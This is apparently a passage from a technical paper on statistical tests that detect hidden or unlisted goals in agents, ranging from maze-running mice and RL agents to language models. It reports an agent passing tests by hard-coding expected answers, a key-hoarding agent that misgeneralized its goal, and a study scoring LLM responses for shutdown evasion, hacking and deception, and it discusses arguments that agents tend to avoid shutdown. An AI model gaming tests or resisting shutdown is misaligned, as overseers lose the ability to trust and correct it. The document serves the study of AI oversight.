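An observer can't compute extra length for a run in which the agent can no longer reach its goal, for example because it has used up its only key. The run is never completed, so its full length can't be compared with that of the shortest route. A common formula in goal recognition makes the probability of a plan proportional to exp(−β × its extra length). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a method based on this formula. In one case, after the agent had locked itself out, the method gave all three gems equal probability. In another, it converged on the only gem the agent could still reach, which was the wrong one. An observer can avoid this problem by counting failures as a separate statistic and computing extra length only for successful runs.

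The distance an agent covers before it turns back also helps identify the kind of mistake. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. Turning back after one step looks like a slip, whereas turning back at the bus stop looks like a failure to plan. Their model combines limited planning with random slips. They showed 18 people runs with various mistakes and asked which gem the agent wanted. The model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.87. Models without planning limits did much worse on runs with planning mistakes but slightly better on runs that contained only slips.

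These results measure how well a model matches human judgments about goals. They don't show that it produces the right number of detours, which a predictive check requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues came closer to testing this when they applied their method to runs by five people. Three quarters of the way through a run, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking task. But a method can recognize goals well and still simulate too few detours, so the observer should first compare simulated and real detours in places that contain no unlisted objects.

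Even an agent that plans well may not minimize distance. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, analyzed location records from pedestrians in two American cities. People strayed further from the shortest path on longer trips, and they took different routes when the start and destination were swapped. A model in which people prefer streets that point toward their destination predicted their paths better than one that minimized distance with random errors. Pereira and colleagues found a weaker preference of the same kind in mice, which also hardly ever made U-turns on the way to a goal. A simulated mouse without these tendencies would make the wrong number of reversals, whatever its goals.

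One response is to learn the agent's habits from demonstrations, as Elhadad does with GRAIL. In Elhadad's example, a person has two equally quick routes to a grocery store and always takes the one through a park. A model that has learned this habit can more easily tell a trip to the store from a trip to work. But it would also predict the park route, so a check on visits to the park would pass even if the person went there for its own sake. An observer looking for unlisted goals should therefore use demonstrations from places without the objects suspected of being goals.

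### Time near objects and order of visits

Some unlisted goals add no length to a run. An agent may linger beside an object when waiting costs nothing, or visit the same places in an unusual order. The time spent within distance r of an object o is

N_o(τ) = Σ 1[dist(s_t, o) ≤ r],

where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The steps in this sum are far from independent, because an agent that stops once for 30 steps adds 30 to the total. The observer should therefore compute N_o for each run and base the standard error on the variation between runs.

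Agents can also spend more time in some places than others without wanting anything there. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice roam overnight in a maze that branched symmetrically into 64 dead ends. The mice visited the most popular dead ends more than ten times as often as the least popular ones, and the outer ones 2.2 times as often as the inner ones.

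Turning habits could produce most of this pattern without any preference for particular places. Rosenberg and colleagues measured four such habits, including a tendency to alternate between left and right, and simulated a walker that had these habits and no destination. It favored the outer dead ends by a factor of 1.97. It also accounted for 51% of the variation in how often mice that received no water in the maze visited each dead end. An observer who compared the real mice with a walker that turned at random would have found many apparent attractions to particular places. Because the four habits are the same at every junction, fitting them would hide little of a real attraction to one place.

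For the order of visits, suppose every candidate goal requires an agent to collect a coin, a lamp and a book, all six orders are equally long, and one route connects each pair of items. The model gives each order a probability of 1/6. The statistic compares O_k, the number of runs with order k, with its expected value over n runs:

X² = Σ (O_k − n/6)² / (n/6).

In 48 runs, an agent uses only the orders coin–lamp–book, lamp–book–coin and book–coin–lamp, 16 times each. Each item comes first, second and third equally often, so a measure of how early the agent collects the lamp would look normal. But X² is 48, and it averages 5 if the model is right. A value of 48 is practically impossible under the model. The agent might prefer to walk clockwise around the room, or it might want to see something visible only from that direction.

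### What the agent does after reaching its goal

Goal models often end the run when the agent reaches its target, so there is no simulated behavior after that point to compare with the observed agent's. To use this later behavior, the observer has to keep watching and decide what the candidate goals predict. An agent that only wants to reach a square should stay there if moving is penalized, but otherwise all its actions are equally good. A simple statistic is the number of runs in which the agent visits object o within k steps after reaching its goal.

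Ten of the mice in the labyrinth were thirsty, and one dead end held a water port. Late in the night, about 75% of their trips from the entrance to the water followed the shortest path. After drinking, they went on to explore the maze in about 90% of cases, and exploration took up 84% of their time there. An observer who ended each run at the port would have missed the exploration that followed and seen only an efficient animal that wanted water.

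The port gave no more water for 90 seconds after each drink, so the thirsty mice might have explored just to pass the time. That is less likely to be the full explanation because the other mice, which had free water in their cage and none in the maze, spent 95% of their time in the maze exploring. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling the maze is rewarding in itself. If so, a candidate set containing only water and the way home would be missing a goal.

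### Analyzing chains of actions in AI agents

For AI agents that browse the web or write code, a trajectory is a chain of clicks, searches and edits. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators focus too much on whether these agents succeed and too little on how. For instance, two agents can both get a failing program to pass its tests, one by fixing the underlying fault and the other by writing in the expected answers for the failing cases. The size and complexity of their edits can help tell the two agents apart.

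Cherep and colleagues define a behavioral test B as a function of an agent's trajectories that separates policies which an ordinary success score cannot. If φ is the property of interest and π_A and π_B are two policies, the requirement is

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

If φ is "has an unlisted goal", no short list of statistics can meet this requirement, because some goals will leave all of them unchanged. The requirement is more realistic for a narrow property, such as "goes out of its way to open files that the task does not need". The definition also compares policies, but an observer has only a limited number of runs. A predictive check helps by showing how much B varies between records from the same policy.

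Methods for finding such patterns are still immature. According to Cherep and colleagues, people who read trajectories can produce useful descriptions, such as that an agent is cautious under uncertainty, but this is slow, subjective and hard to scale. The researchers call for automated tools that identify, summarize and compare patterns of behavior, and note that related tools for interpreting the internal workings of AI models may not yet be reliable.

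Their main example of progress is their own earlier work on agents that choose between options with several attributes. They could tell from the sequence of actions whether an agent looked for the best option or settled for one that was good enough. The agents often relied on fragile rules of thumb whose flaws did not always show up in their payoffs.

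## Counting resources the agent did not need

An observer who counts detours past an object, or time spent near it, must first choose which objects to watch. Resources may be a safer choice than any particular object, because an agent can use money, tools or access to a building for many different ends. Someone who secretly wants to build a boat and someone who secretly wants to move abroad may both start by saving money. A single count of surplus acquisition, the resources an agent gathers beyond what any candidate goal requires, can therefore respond to both goals. How well this works depends on how many goals call for extra resources, which philosophers and computer scientists dispute.

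### How much an agent needs

For each run i, let R_i be the amount of a resource that the agent gathers. Let N_i be the largest amount that any plausible candidate goal would require in that run, where "plausible" might mean a posterior probability above 1%. The surplus over all runs is

S = Σ max(0, R_i − N_i).

Setting negative differences to zero stops S from depending on which candidate is right. If one candidate involves opening one door and another involves opening three, the total number of keys mostly shows which goal the agent is pursuing, and the fit adjusts to it. Neither candidate explains keys beyond the third. However, an agent that needs one key and likes keys can take two extra ones without raising S, until its other behavior rules out the three-door goal.

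N_i has to include sensible reserves, because an agent may not know how much it will need. Suppose there are four doors ahead, each locked with probability 1/2, and each locked door uses up a key. Collecting a key now costs two steps, and going back for a missing one costs ten. It is worth taking another key if

P(the agent will need it) × 10 > 2,

which means a probability above 20%. The agent will need a first key with probability 94%, a second with 69%, a third with 31% and a fourth with 6%. It should take three keys, although it will use only two on average. An observer who set N_i at the average need would find a surplus of one key in every run, even if the agent had no interest in keys.

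Taking a fourth key adds two steps and saves about 0.6 of a step on average, a net loss of about 1.4 steps. At β = 2, the Boltzmann model predicts that an agent already holding three keys will take the fourth 6% of the time, or 3 times in 50 chances. If it takes the key 9 times, the excess is 3.6 standard deviations. As with detours, the estimate of β has to come from choices that don't involve keys.

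The calculation also depends on what the agent believes. If it thinks each door is locked with probability 3/4, it has a 32% chance of needing a fourth key, and taking one is sensible. The observer should therefore compute N_i for the most pessimistic beliefs the agent could reasonably hold.

### Measuring open options

An observer who counts resources has to decide in advance what qualifies as one. An alternative is to measure how well the agent could still do, on average, over a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define this quantity for a situation s as

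POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution, and V*_R is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts optimally from s onward. The discount rate γ makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current situation, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The capitals come from the original definition and also distinguish POWER from the power of a test.

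Suppose an agent can go to one of several rooms and stay there, and the reward for each room is a random number between 0 and 1. With one room available, POWER is 1/2. With two rooms it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, and with n rooms it is n/(n + 1). A key to a third room raises POWER from 0.67 to 0.75, while a key to an eleventh room adds less than 0.01. If the random goals concern only rooms, a key that fits no lock adds nothing to POWER, even though a count of surplus keys would include it.

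To use POWER as a discrepancy statistic, the observer draws a few hundred reward functions, finds the best policy for each, and averages the results at the start and end of every run. The observer then compares the change in POWER in the real runs with the change in the simulated runs.

POWER barely responds to resources that the agent can take or leave at any time. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two situations in one step either way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two situations differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore has almost the same POWER whether a key is in its pocket or on the floor beside it. The measure is more useful when a choice is irreversible, such as going through a door that locks behind the agent.

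POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, five final states are available, but two are so hard to discover that the agent knows how to reach only three. With rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER would be 5/6 by the standard definition but only 3/4 given what it knows. The observer should use the lower figure, because an agent is unlikely to collect a tool to gain options it doesn't know about.

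### An agent that collected too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that collected more keys than it could use. They adapted a maze game so that the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up one key per chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

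In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues don't report how often either behavior occurred. Their appendix shows only that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training.

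In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, the surplus S is zero whatever the agent's goal is, because every key has a use. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, an agent that collects all the keys has a surplus of five. S can therefore be informative only where a resource is more plentiful than any candidate goal requires.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because it found keys more often than it opened chests, and the two went together in training. The agent had apparently come to seek keys for their own sake, since it tried to reach keys it already had. S would have been just as high if the agent had been saving the keys for some other purpose. The statistic can therefore help detect a goal whether the agent values the resource as an end or as a means, but an alarm does not show which.

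### Do most goals call for extra resources?

Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that certain means, including resources, help with so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The important number for an observer is q, the share of plausible unlisted goals that would make the agent gather a surplus. An agent usually has the same goals in every run, so collecting more runs helps only if its unlisted goal is one that makes it gather a surplus.

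Suppose a test based on S has 90% power against the goals that raise S and a 5% alarm rate for the rest. If q is 75%, its average power is 69%. If q is 50%, the average is about 48%, and even unlimited data would raise it to only about 53%.

Turner and colleagues argue formally that most goals favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent comes to a fork with one final state on the left and three on the right. Whenever the left-hand state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with one on the right makes going right the better choice. So at least half of the ways to assign the same four rewards favor going right. In this example the share is 3/4, because three of the four places the highest reward could be are on the right. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result and conclude that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, since shutdown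 rules out every other final state.

The step from open options to resources is only a conjecture in their paper. They also construct a case where most goals favor the choice with less POWER. One state leads to three end points and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to only two of the same three and has a POWER of 2/3. The first state is a detour unless the agent wants the end point that the second can't reach, so it is the best choice for only one goal in three. In this case, an observer looking for unusual increases in POWER would miss the other two thirds of goals.

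In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and would probably fail. What an agent counts as a drawback depends on its desires, so an observer who doesn't know those desires can't assume that the drawbacks are small. When Gallow models an agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, the agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. If the same holds for an unlisted goal that acts alongside a listed one, q is at most about 50%.

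Gallow does find biases toward choices that allow more choices later, leave less to chance, and preserve one's desires. This suggests the observer should count the options an agent keeps open, such as decisions it postpones or doors it avoids locking, rather than the coins it picks up. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that an agent's reasons to avoid human override do not depend on any assumed distribution of goals, but concedes that the size of such biases is an open question.

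An observer can partly answer the objection about collection time by placing a resource where it takes almost no time to collect, but the agent might still dislike having it for a reason nobody has thought of. If collecting it takes no time or effort at all, the agent is indifferent between taking it and leaving it under candidate goals that have no use for it, so the observer has to test whether the agent takes it more than half the time.

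Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney compares situations by the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about in them. If one situation offers every distribution that a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, practically any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. Money, energy or computing power might extend the range this way, although Tarsney notes that supposing a resource helps with every end takes some idealization.

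If this is right, the candidate goals may also call for more of the resource, which would raise N_i and eliminate the surplus. The best place to look for a surplus is therefore where every candidate goal is already certain to succeed. For example, an agent that wants to reach a square and is certain to reach it gains from extra money only if it also has a second, less certain goal.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A magnet lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that regards one outcome as worthless and the other nine as perfect gets an expected value of 1 with the shield and 0.92 with the magnet.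 An agent that regards one outcome as perfect and the rest as worthless gets 0.11 with the shield and 0.25 with the magnet.

Neither tool is better for unknown goals in general, so an observer who counts only magnets may miss agents that mainly want to avoid a disaster. Counting tools that prevent bad outcomes separately from tools that help achieve good ones avoids this problem but requires an extra test. Tarsney makes an exception for nearly absolute power, which is attractive to agents with almost any goal unless pursuing it would mean giving up a lot or they can already expect a very good outcome. Few agents in environments like these could gain that much control.

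Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether counting goals can predict behavior at all. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a single state. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same, the number of states is weak evidence of what it will choose.

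POWER depends on how the observer divides the world into states, which is a serious problem for using it as a test statistic. A closet treated as one state has a POWER of 1/2. If the observer instead treats it as ten squares, and the agent can settle on any of them, its POWER is 10/11, higher than that of a hallway leading to three rooms. The observer has to merge states that no plausible goal would distinguish, which requires some idea of what unlisted goals are like.

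Thorstad also argues that swapping rewards does not describe how agents acquire their goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. So the observer can't find q by counting reward functions and needs evidence about the goals that similar agents have acquired. Agents also have several goals at once. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it. An agent with an unlisted goal that calls for resources may likewise gather no surplus because it cares more about something else.

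These arguments mainly target a much stronger claim, that many artificial agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Taking two spare keys is a far smaller step, but small departures like this are enough for a statistic to be useful. Thorstad also offers weak evidence that modern systems would not repeat the mistake in the chest game. When Thorstad suggested collecting keys without opening chests, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rejected the idea. The answer shows that the model understood the purpose of the game, but counting the keys it collects in a maze would better test its behavior.

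### Judged text is not a count of resources

Most of the dispute over q is theoretical, but researchers have also looked for convergent behavior in language models. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed signs of behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking or deception.

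The share of positive responses was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 38.2% after training on preferences between pairs of answers. During the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, the share peaked at 46.1% near step 200 and fell to 11.8% by the end. These figures are imprecise because there were only 76 tasks. The 95% intervals are 34% to 58% at the peak and 5% to 20% at the end. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little reason to acquire resources or preserve itself.

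A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of responses on average, with a low of 55.3% near the peak and a high of 88.2% at the end. This is weaker support than it seems, because Gemini appears to have given nearly every response a score of zero. After fine-tuning and at the final checkpoint, the agreement rate exactly equals the share of responses that GPT-4o marked negative, and the average gap between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's own average score. If Gemini did score this way, the rise and fall appears only in GPT-4o's judgments, and agreement was higher at the end only because GPT-4o marked fewer responses positive.

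Even with perfect agreement, these figures would not measure surplus acquisition. None of the six task types counts resources, and a model can describe a plan in text without facing any of the drawbacks of carrying it out. Some prompts also invite the behavior, such as one that asks a model organizing a climate conference to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". The judge does not estimate how much access or secrecy the task required, so there is no N_i to subtract.

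For an agent that works on a computer, the observer could instead count the files it opens, the passwords it uses or the storage it reserves. Two people reading the same activity log should get the same total. They could still disagree about how many files the task required, but they can settle this before reading the log, for instance by having several programmers do the task.

### Harmless surpluses and goals that leave none

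An agent may gather a surplus out of caution, but it should then stop once it knows what it needs. In the example with four doors, an agent that has passed three of them can use at most one more key. If it already has one and keeps collecting, caution no longer explains its behavior.

An agent may also pick up a tool it doesn't need to find out what the tool does. Tarsney notes that free information never reduces what an agent can bring about, so agents with almost any goal have some reason to explore. A surplus from this kind of exploration should shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, which the observer can check by comparing early runs with later ones. If the surplus doesn't shrink, the agent may have an unlisted goal of exploring for its own sake, as the mice in the labyrinth seemed to.

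Thoroughness learned in training is harder to rule out. A programming agent may have learned to read every file before it changes anything, because this usually prevented mistakes. It will then read many files it does not need, with no further purpose. The agent in the chest game also learned its habit in mazes where collecting every key made sense, and its behavior alone may not show whether it wanted keys or was following a routine. One way to estimate the normal surplus is to watch other agents with similar training on tasks where the extra resources have no conceivable use.

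Other goals produce no surplus. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery, so if this goal is missing from the candidate set, S will not reveal it. Nor will S reveal a wish to avoid dark rooms or to walk close to the wall. Avoiding dark rooms may even reduce the surplus, if the extra resources are in those rooms.

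An agent that wants a resource may also sensibly wait to take it if the resource is heavy, if someone might object, or if it will still be there later. An observer who watches only the first 100 steps of each run would find no surplus, however many runs there are. To detect such an agent, the observer can watch it just before the opportunity ends, for example when a storeroom is about to close for good.

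## Changing things that no listed goal cares about

An observer who can alter the environment can test for a missing goal without waiting for a tie or a surplus to occur. In a paired perturbation, the observer runs the agent in two versions of a situation that differ only in something irrelevant to every candidate goal, such as the color of the floor or the side of the room an object is on. Each candidate goal takes the same effort and resources in both versions, so an agent that pursues only those goals should behave the same way in both. If it doesn't, something outside the candidate set is influencing it.

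### Why fitting cannot hide the difference

Let T_A and T_B be the values of some statistic in the two versions, for example the number of steps the agent spends in the left half of the room. The observer tests the difference,

D = T_A − T_B.

Every candidate goal gives the same probabilities in both versions, whatever the value of β. The expected value of D is therefore zero under the whole fitted model, and the observer doesn't need to know which candidate is right or how reliable the agent is.

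If the observer swaps the two runs in a pair, so that the run from version A counts as the run from version B, the swapped record is as probable under the model as the original. The feature totals used for fitting stay the same, because they sum over both runs, but D changes sign. D is therefore uncorrelated with the feature totals, so its R² is zero and the fit absorbs none of it. The parameters still affect how much D varies, since a careless agent is less consistent from run to run, but the observer can estimate that variation directly from the data.

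The comparison also works without the Boltzmann model. It requires only that the change make no difference to an agent with listed goals, whereas a test at a tie requires an even split. An agent that always turns left will do so in both versions, so the habit cancels out.

Pairs can be compared at any choice, but the comparison is most sensitive at ties. If p is the probability that the agent takes the option near an object, a weak attraction worth v changes p by about βv p(1 − p). Divided by its standard error, this change is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at a tie, where p = 1/2. With β = 2, an option that is two steps worse than the best one has p = 1.8%, and detecting a weak attraction there takes about 14 times as many runs as at a tie.

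### Testing the difference

Suppose an observer runs an agent in eight rooms, once with a lamp on the left and once with the lamp on the right. The differences in the number of steps spent in the left half are 5, 3, −1, 4, 2, 6, 2 and 7, which add up to 28. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which gives 3.9 and a two-sided p-value of 0.006. This p-value relies on the differences being roughly normal, which is hard to judge from eight numbers.

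The permutation version avoids that assumption. If the lamp has no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. Two of them give a total of 28 or more and two give −28 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/256, or 0.016. If the observer has several runs of each version in the same room, they can shuffle the labels "lamp on the left" and "lamp on the right" within each room.

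Either test can give a false result if the agent remembers earlier runs. If the agent always meets the left-hand version first, any learning between runs will look like an effect of the lamp. The observer can prevent this by choosing the order of each pair at random.

### Checking that no candidate cares about the change

It is easy to misjudge which features affect a goal. A key makes no difference to an agent crossing an open room, but it matters a great deal if one candidate target is behind a locked door. The observer can check whether a feature affects each candidate goal.

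1. Match every situation and action in one version with its counterpart in the other. If the observer mirrors a room, "left" in the original corresponds to "right" in the copy.
2. For every candidate goal that is still plausible, compute the action values in both versions and check that the differences in value between actions are the same.
3. Simulate the fitted model in both versions, along with a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, and check that D averages close to zero.

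Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study agents that learn the wrong goal in training. They say that a maze layout does not distinguish a mistaken goal from the intended one if every policy that is optimal for the mistaken goal is also optimal for the intended one. An observer could similarly compare the optimal policies for one goal in two versions, but this would miss some differences in predicted behaviour. If a wrong turn adds one step in one version and five in the other, the optimal policy is the same, yet the Boltzmann model predicts more errors in the first. The observer can detect this difference by comparing the values themselves.

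In the main example, a mouse may be heading for a piece of cheese or for the corner where the cheese usually is. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's destination under the first goal but not the second. An observer who has listed both goals can use this change to choose between them, but a response to the change is not evidence of a third goal.

The two versions also have to be equally easy to perceive. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied a maze game in which agents seemed to prefer a yellow gem to a red line. The game shrinks its images before passing them to the agent, which made lines invisible about 50% of the time but gems only about 20%. An agent can't go to an object it can't see, so the researchers redrew both objects before measuring any preference.

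### Moving an object to the other route

A habit of turning left could explain why the agent passed the useless key in 30 of 40 runs as well as a liking for keys could. To tell which it is, the observer moves the key to the right-hand route and watches another 40 runs. An agent that only likes keys should now go left about 10 times, while an agent that only has the habit should again go left about 30 times.

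Suppose it goes left 18 times. If h is the habit's contribution to the log-odds of going left and a is the contribution of the key, then

h + a = ln(30/10) = 1.10 with the key on the left,

h − a = ln(18/22) = −0.20 with the key on the right.

Solving these gives h = 0.45 and a = 0.65, so the agent appears to have both a habit and an attraction to the key. At β = 2, the key is worth about a third of a step. When the observer shuffles the labels among the 80 runs, a difference of 12 or more in either direction occurs with probability 0.012.

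We can test the assumption that the two influences add together by running a third version with no key. If they do, the habit alone should send the agent left in 61% of runs, or about 24 of 40.

Moving the key usually works better than removing it. Removing it leaves a barer scene, which may itself affect the agent, whereas moving it keeps the same objects in view. Moving it also doubles the effect. An agent with no habit of favoring one side that passes the key 75% of the time goes left in 75% of runs with the key on the left, 25% with it on the right, and 50% with no key. Detecting a weak attraction therefore takes about four times as many runs when the key is removed as when it is moved. Splitting the original 40 runs evenly between the two positions would not reduce power. The agent would go left in about 15 of the 20 runs with the key on the left and 5 of the 20 with it on the right,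 which is the same 3.2 standard errors as before.

### Mirrored and rotated grids

Arghal and colleagues applied this kind of design to the language model gpt-oss-20b. The model saw a whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each of the 300 grids.

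Arghal and colleagues then altered every grid in four ways: reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapping the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. They compared the 300 originals with their altered copies using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of their difference and checks whether the positive or the negative differences tend to rank higher. The test gave the following p-values, where accuracy means the share of moves that lie on a shortest path.

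| Change | Success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Rotation | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Start and goal swapped | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Transposition | 0.95 | 0.60 |

None of these differences is significant. With 300 pairs, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of a sixth of a standard deviation, so a large effect on either measure is unlikely.

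Arghal, Chen and colleagues explain in *Introducing Project Telos* that if an agent keeps going to the goal's old position after the researchers transpose the grid, it was pursuing that position and not the goal. Such an agent would fail often in the altered grids, so the results count strongly against this possibility.

They are much weaker evidence against a preference for certain directions, which the same post raises as a possible cause of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the goal is up and to the right, and the agent goes right whenever the two moves are equally good. In the mirror image, where the goal is up and to the left, it might go up first. All its moves would be optimal in both grids, so its success and accuracy would be perfect. An observer could find the preference by comparing how often the agent takes the horizontal move at ties in the original and in the mirror image.

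### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless object would influence the agent. In one type of grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17.0%, and 75.0% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In a third type of grid, which had two shortest paths and a key on one of them, the pickup rate was 67.3%.

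The researchers say they generated 100 runs for each of the first two types of grid, and 100 pairs of runs, with and without the key, for the two-path grid. The percentages imply smaller samples, because no whole number out of 100 gives 98.9% or 67.3%. Without the door, the figures match 15 pickups in 88 runs or 16 in 94. In the two-path grid, they match 66 pickups in 98 runs or 33 in 49.

A pickup rate of 17% means little unless we know how often the agent would cross that square if the key weren't there. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured such a baseline in their mazes by adding an invisible object, which their agent stepped on about 20% of the time on its way to something else. That figure does not carry over to a different agent in a different grid, but it shows that accidental pickups can be common. But if the key was off every shortest path, an agent with an average accuracy of 97.2% would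 seldom have reached it by accident.

The 75% figure is a share of the agent's mistakes, not of its runs, and its chance level depends on where the key is. If the goal is above the agent and to its right in an open area, the non-optimal moves are down and left. Both bring the agent closer to a key that is below it and to its left. Only one does if the key is above it and to its left, and neither does if the key is above it and to its right. A random mistake would therefore approach the key 100%, 50% or 0% of the time. Arghal and colleagues don't report a chance level or the number of mistakes. There may have been few mistakes, and they were probably not independent. One run failed to reach the goal within the 30-move limit, and it alone could account for a large share of them.

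The result from the two-path grid is the most convincing of the three. Compared with an even split, 66 pickups in 98 runs gives p < 0.001, and 33 in 49 gives p ≈ 0.02. But an even split may be the wrong comparison, because the agent could favor that path for its direction or for where it appears in the text. The agent also reached the goal in only about three quarters of these runs, so some runs may not have followed either path to the end.

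The right comparison is with the runs on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues did these runs, but they list the pickup rate as not applicable and don't report how often the agent crossed the square where the key had been. With 98 runs of each version, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sample test if the agent crossed that square in 54% or more of the runs without a key. With 49 runs of each, the difference would not be significant even at a crossing rate of 49%, because the control rate also has sampling error.

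The comparisons they do report provide little evidence about attraction to the key. They conclude that the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but this is a difference of four runs in 98 or two in 49, which could easily be due to chance. They also report that the two runs in a pair had an average of 65.6% of their visited squares in common, and they take this as a sign that the key changed the agent's behavior substantially.

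However, two runs without a key would also differ, since the agent has two paths to choose from. Suppose it splits evenly between them when there is no key. The probability that the two runs in a pair take the same path is then

0.673 × 0.5 + 0.327 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Overlap is a poor statistic here, even though it comes from a well-designed pair, because the result would be the same if the agent took the key's path every time. A much clearer test would be to move the key to the other path in half of the runs and count how often the agent follows the key.

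### What moving the cheese adds to a regression

Observers who can't edit the environment often use regression instead to look for unlisted influences. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a neural network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

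Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the corner region and the paths to the two destinations split at some square, which forced the network to choose. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances raised this to 82.4%. The distances were

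- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner,
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The network was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater. The effect of the third, straight-line distance, is surprising because the network can't walk through walls. For an agent with the goal of reaching the cheese soon, only the number of steps should matter. If straight-line distance has an effect of its own, neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" explains it. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

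The regression supports this only weakly. In random mazes, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese and the number of steps between them have a correlation of 0.886, so each can largely stand in for the other. Removing straight-line distance from the regression lowered its accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, and removing the number of steps lowered it to 81.9%. Straight-line distance could also appear to matter because the regression assumes the wrong shape for the effect of steps. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, the coefficient for steps was negative every time, while the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero for three networks and positive for one.

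Editing a maze can separate the two distances. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes with the same straight-line distance to the cheese but different path lengths. The network was far less likely to head for the cheese when the path was longer. This is good evidence that path length matters, but a goal of reaching the cheese already predicts it. To test for the unlisted influence, an observer would have to make the opposite edit, keeping the number of steps fixed and rearranging the walls so that the cheese is closer in a straight line.

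They also placed the cheese on each open square of a maze in turn and measured how likely the network was to go straight there. The walls and starting point stayed the same, so other features of the maze could not explain the results. The network was more likely to go to a square when the cheese was on it, which shows that cheese attracts the network and isn't just where it was going anyway. But moving the cheese changes both distances at once, so this test can't show which of them the network responds to.

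### Goal, distraction or wording?

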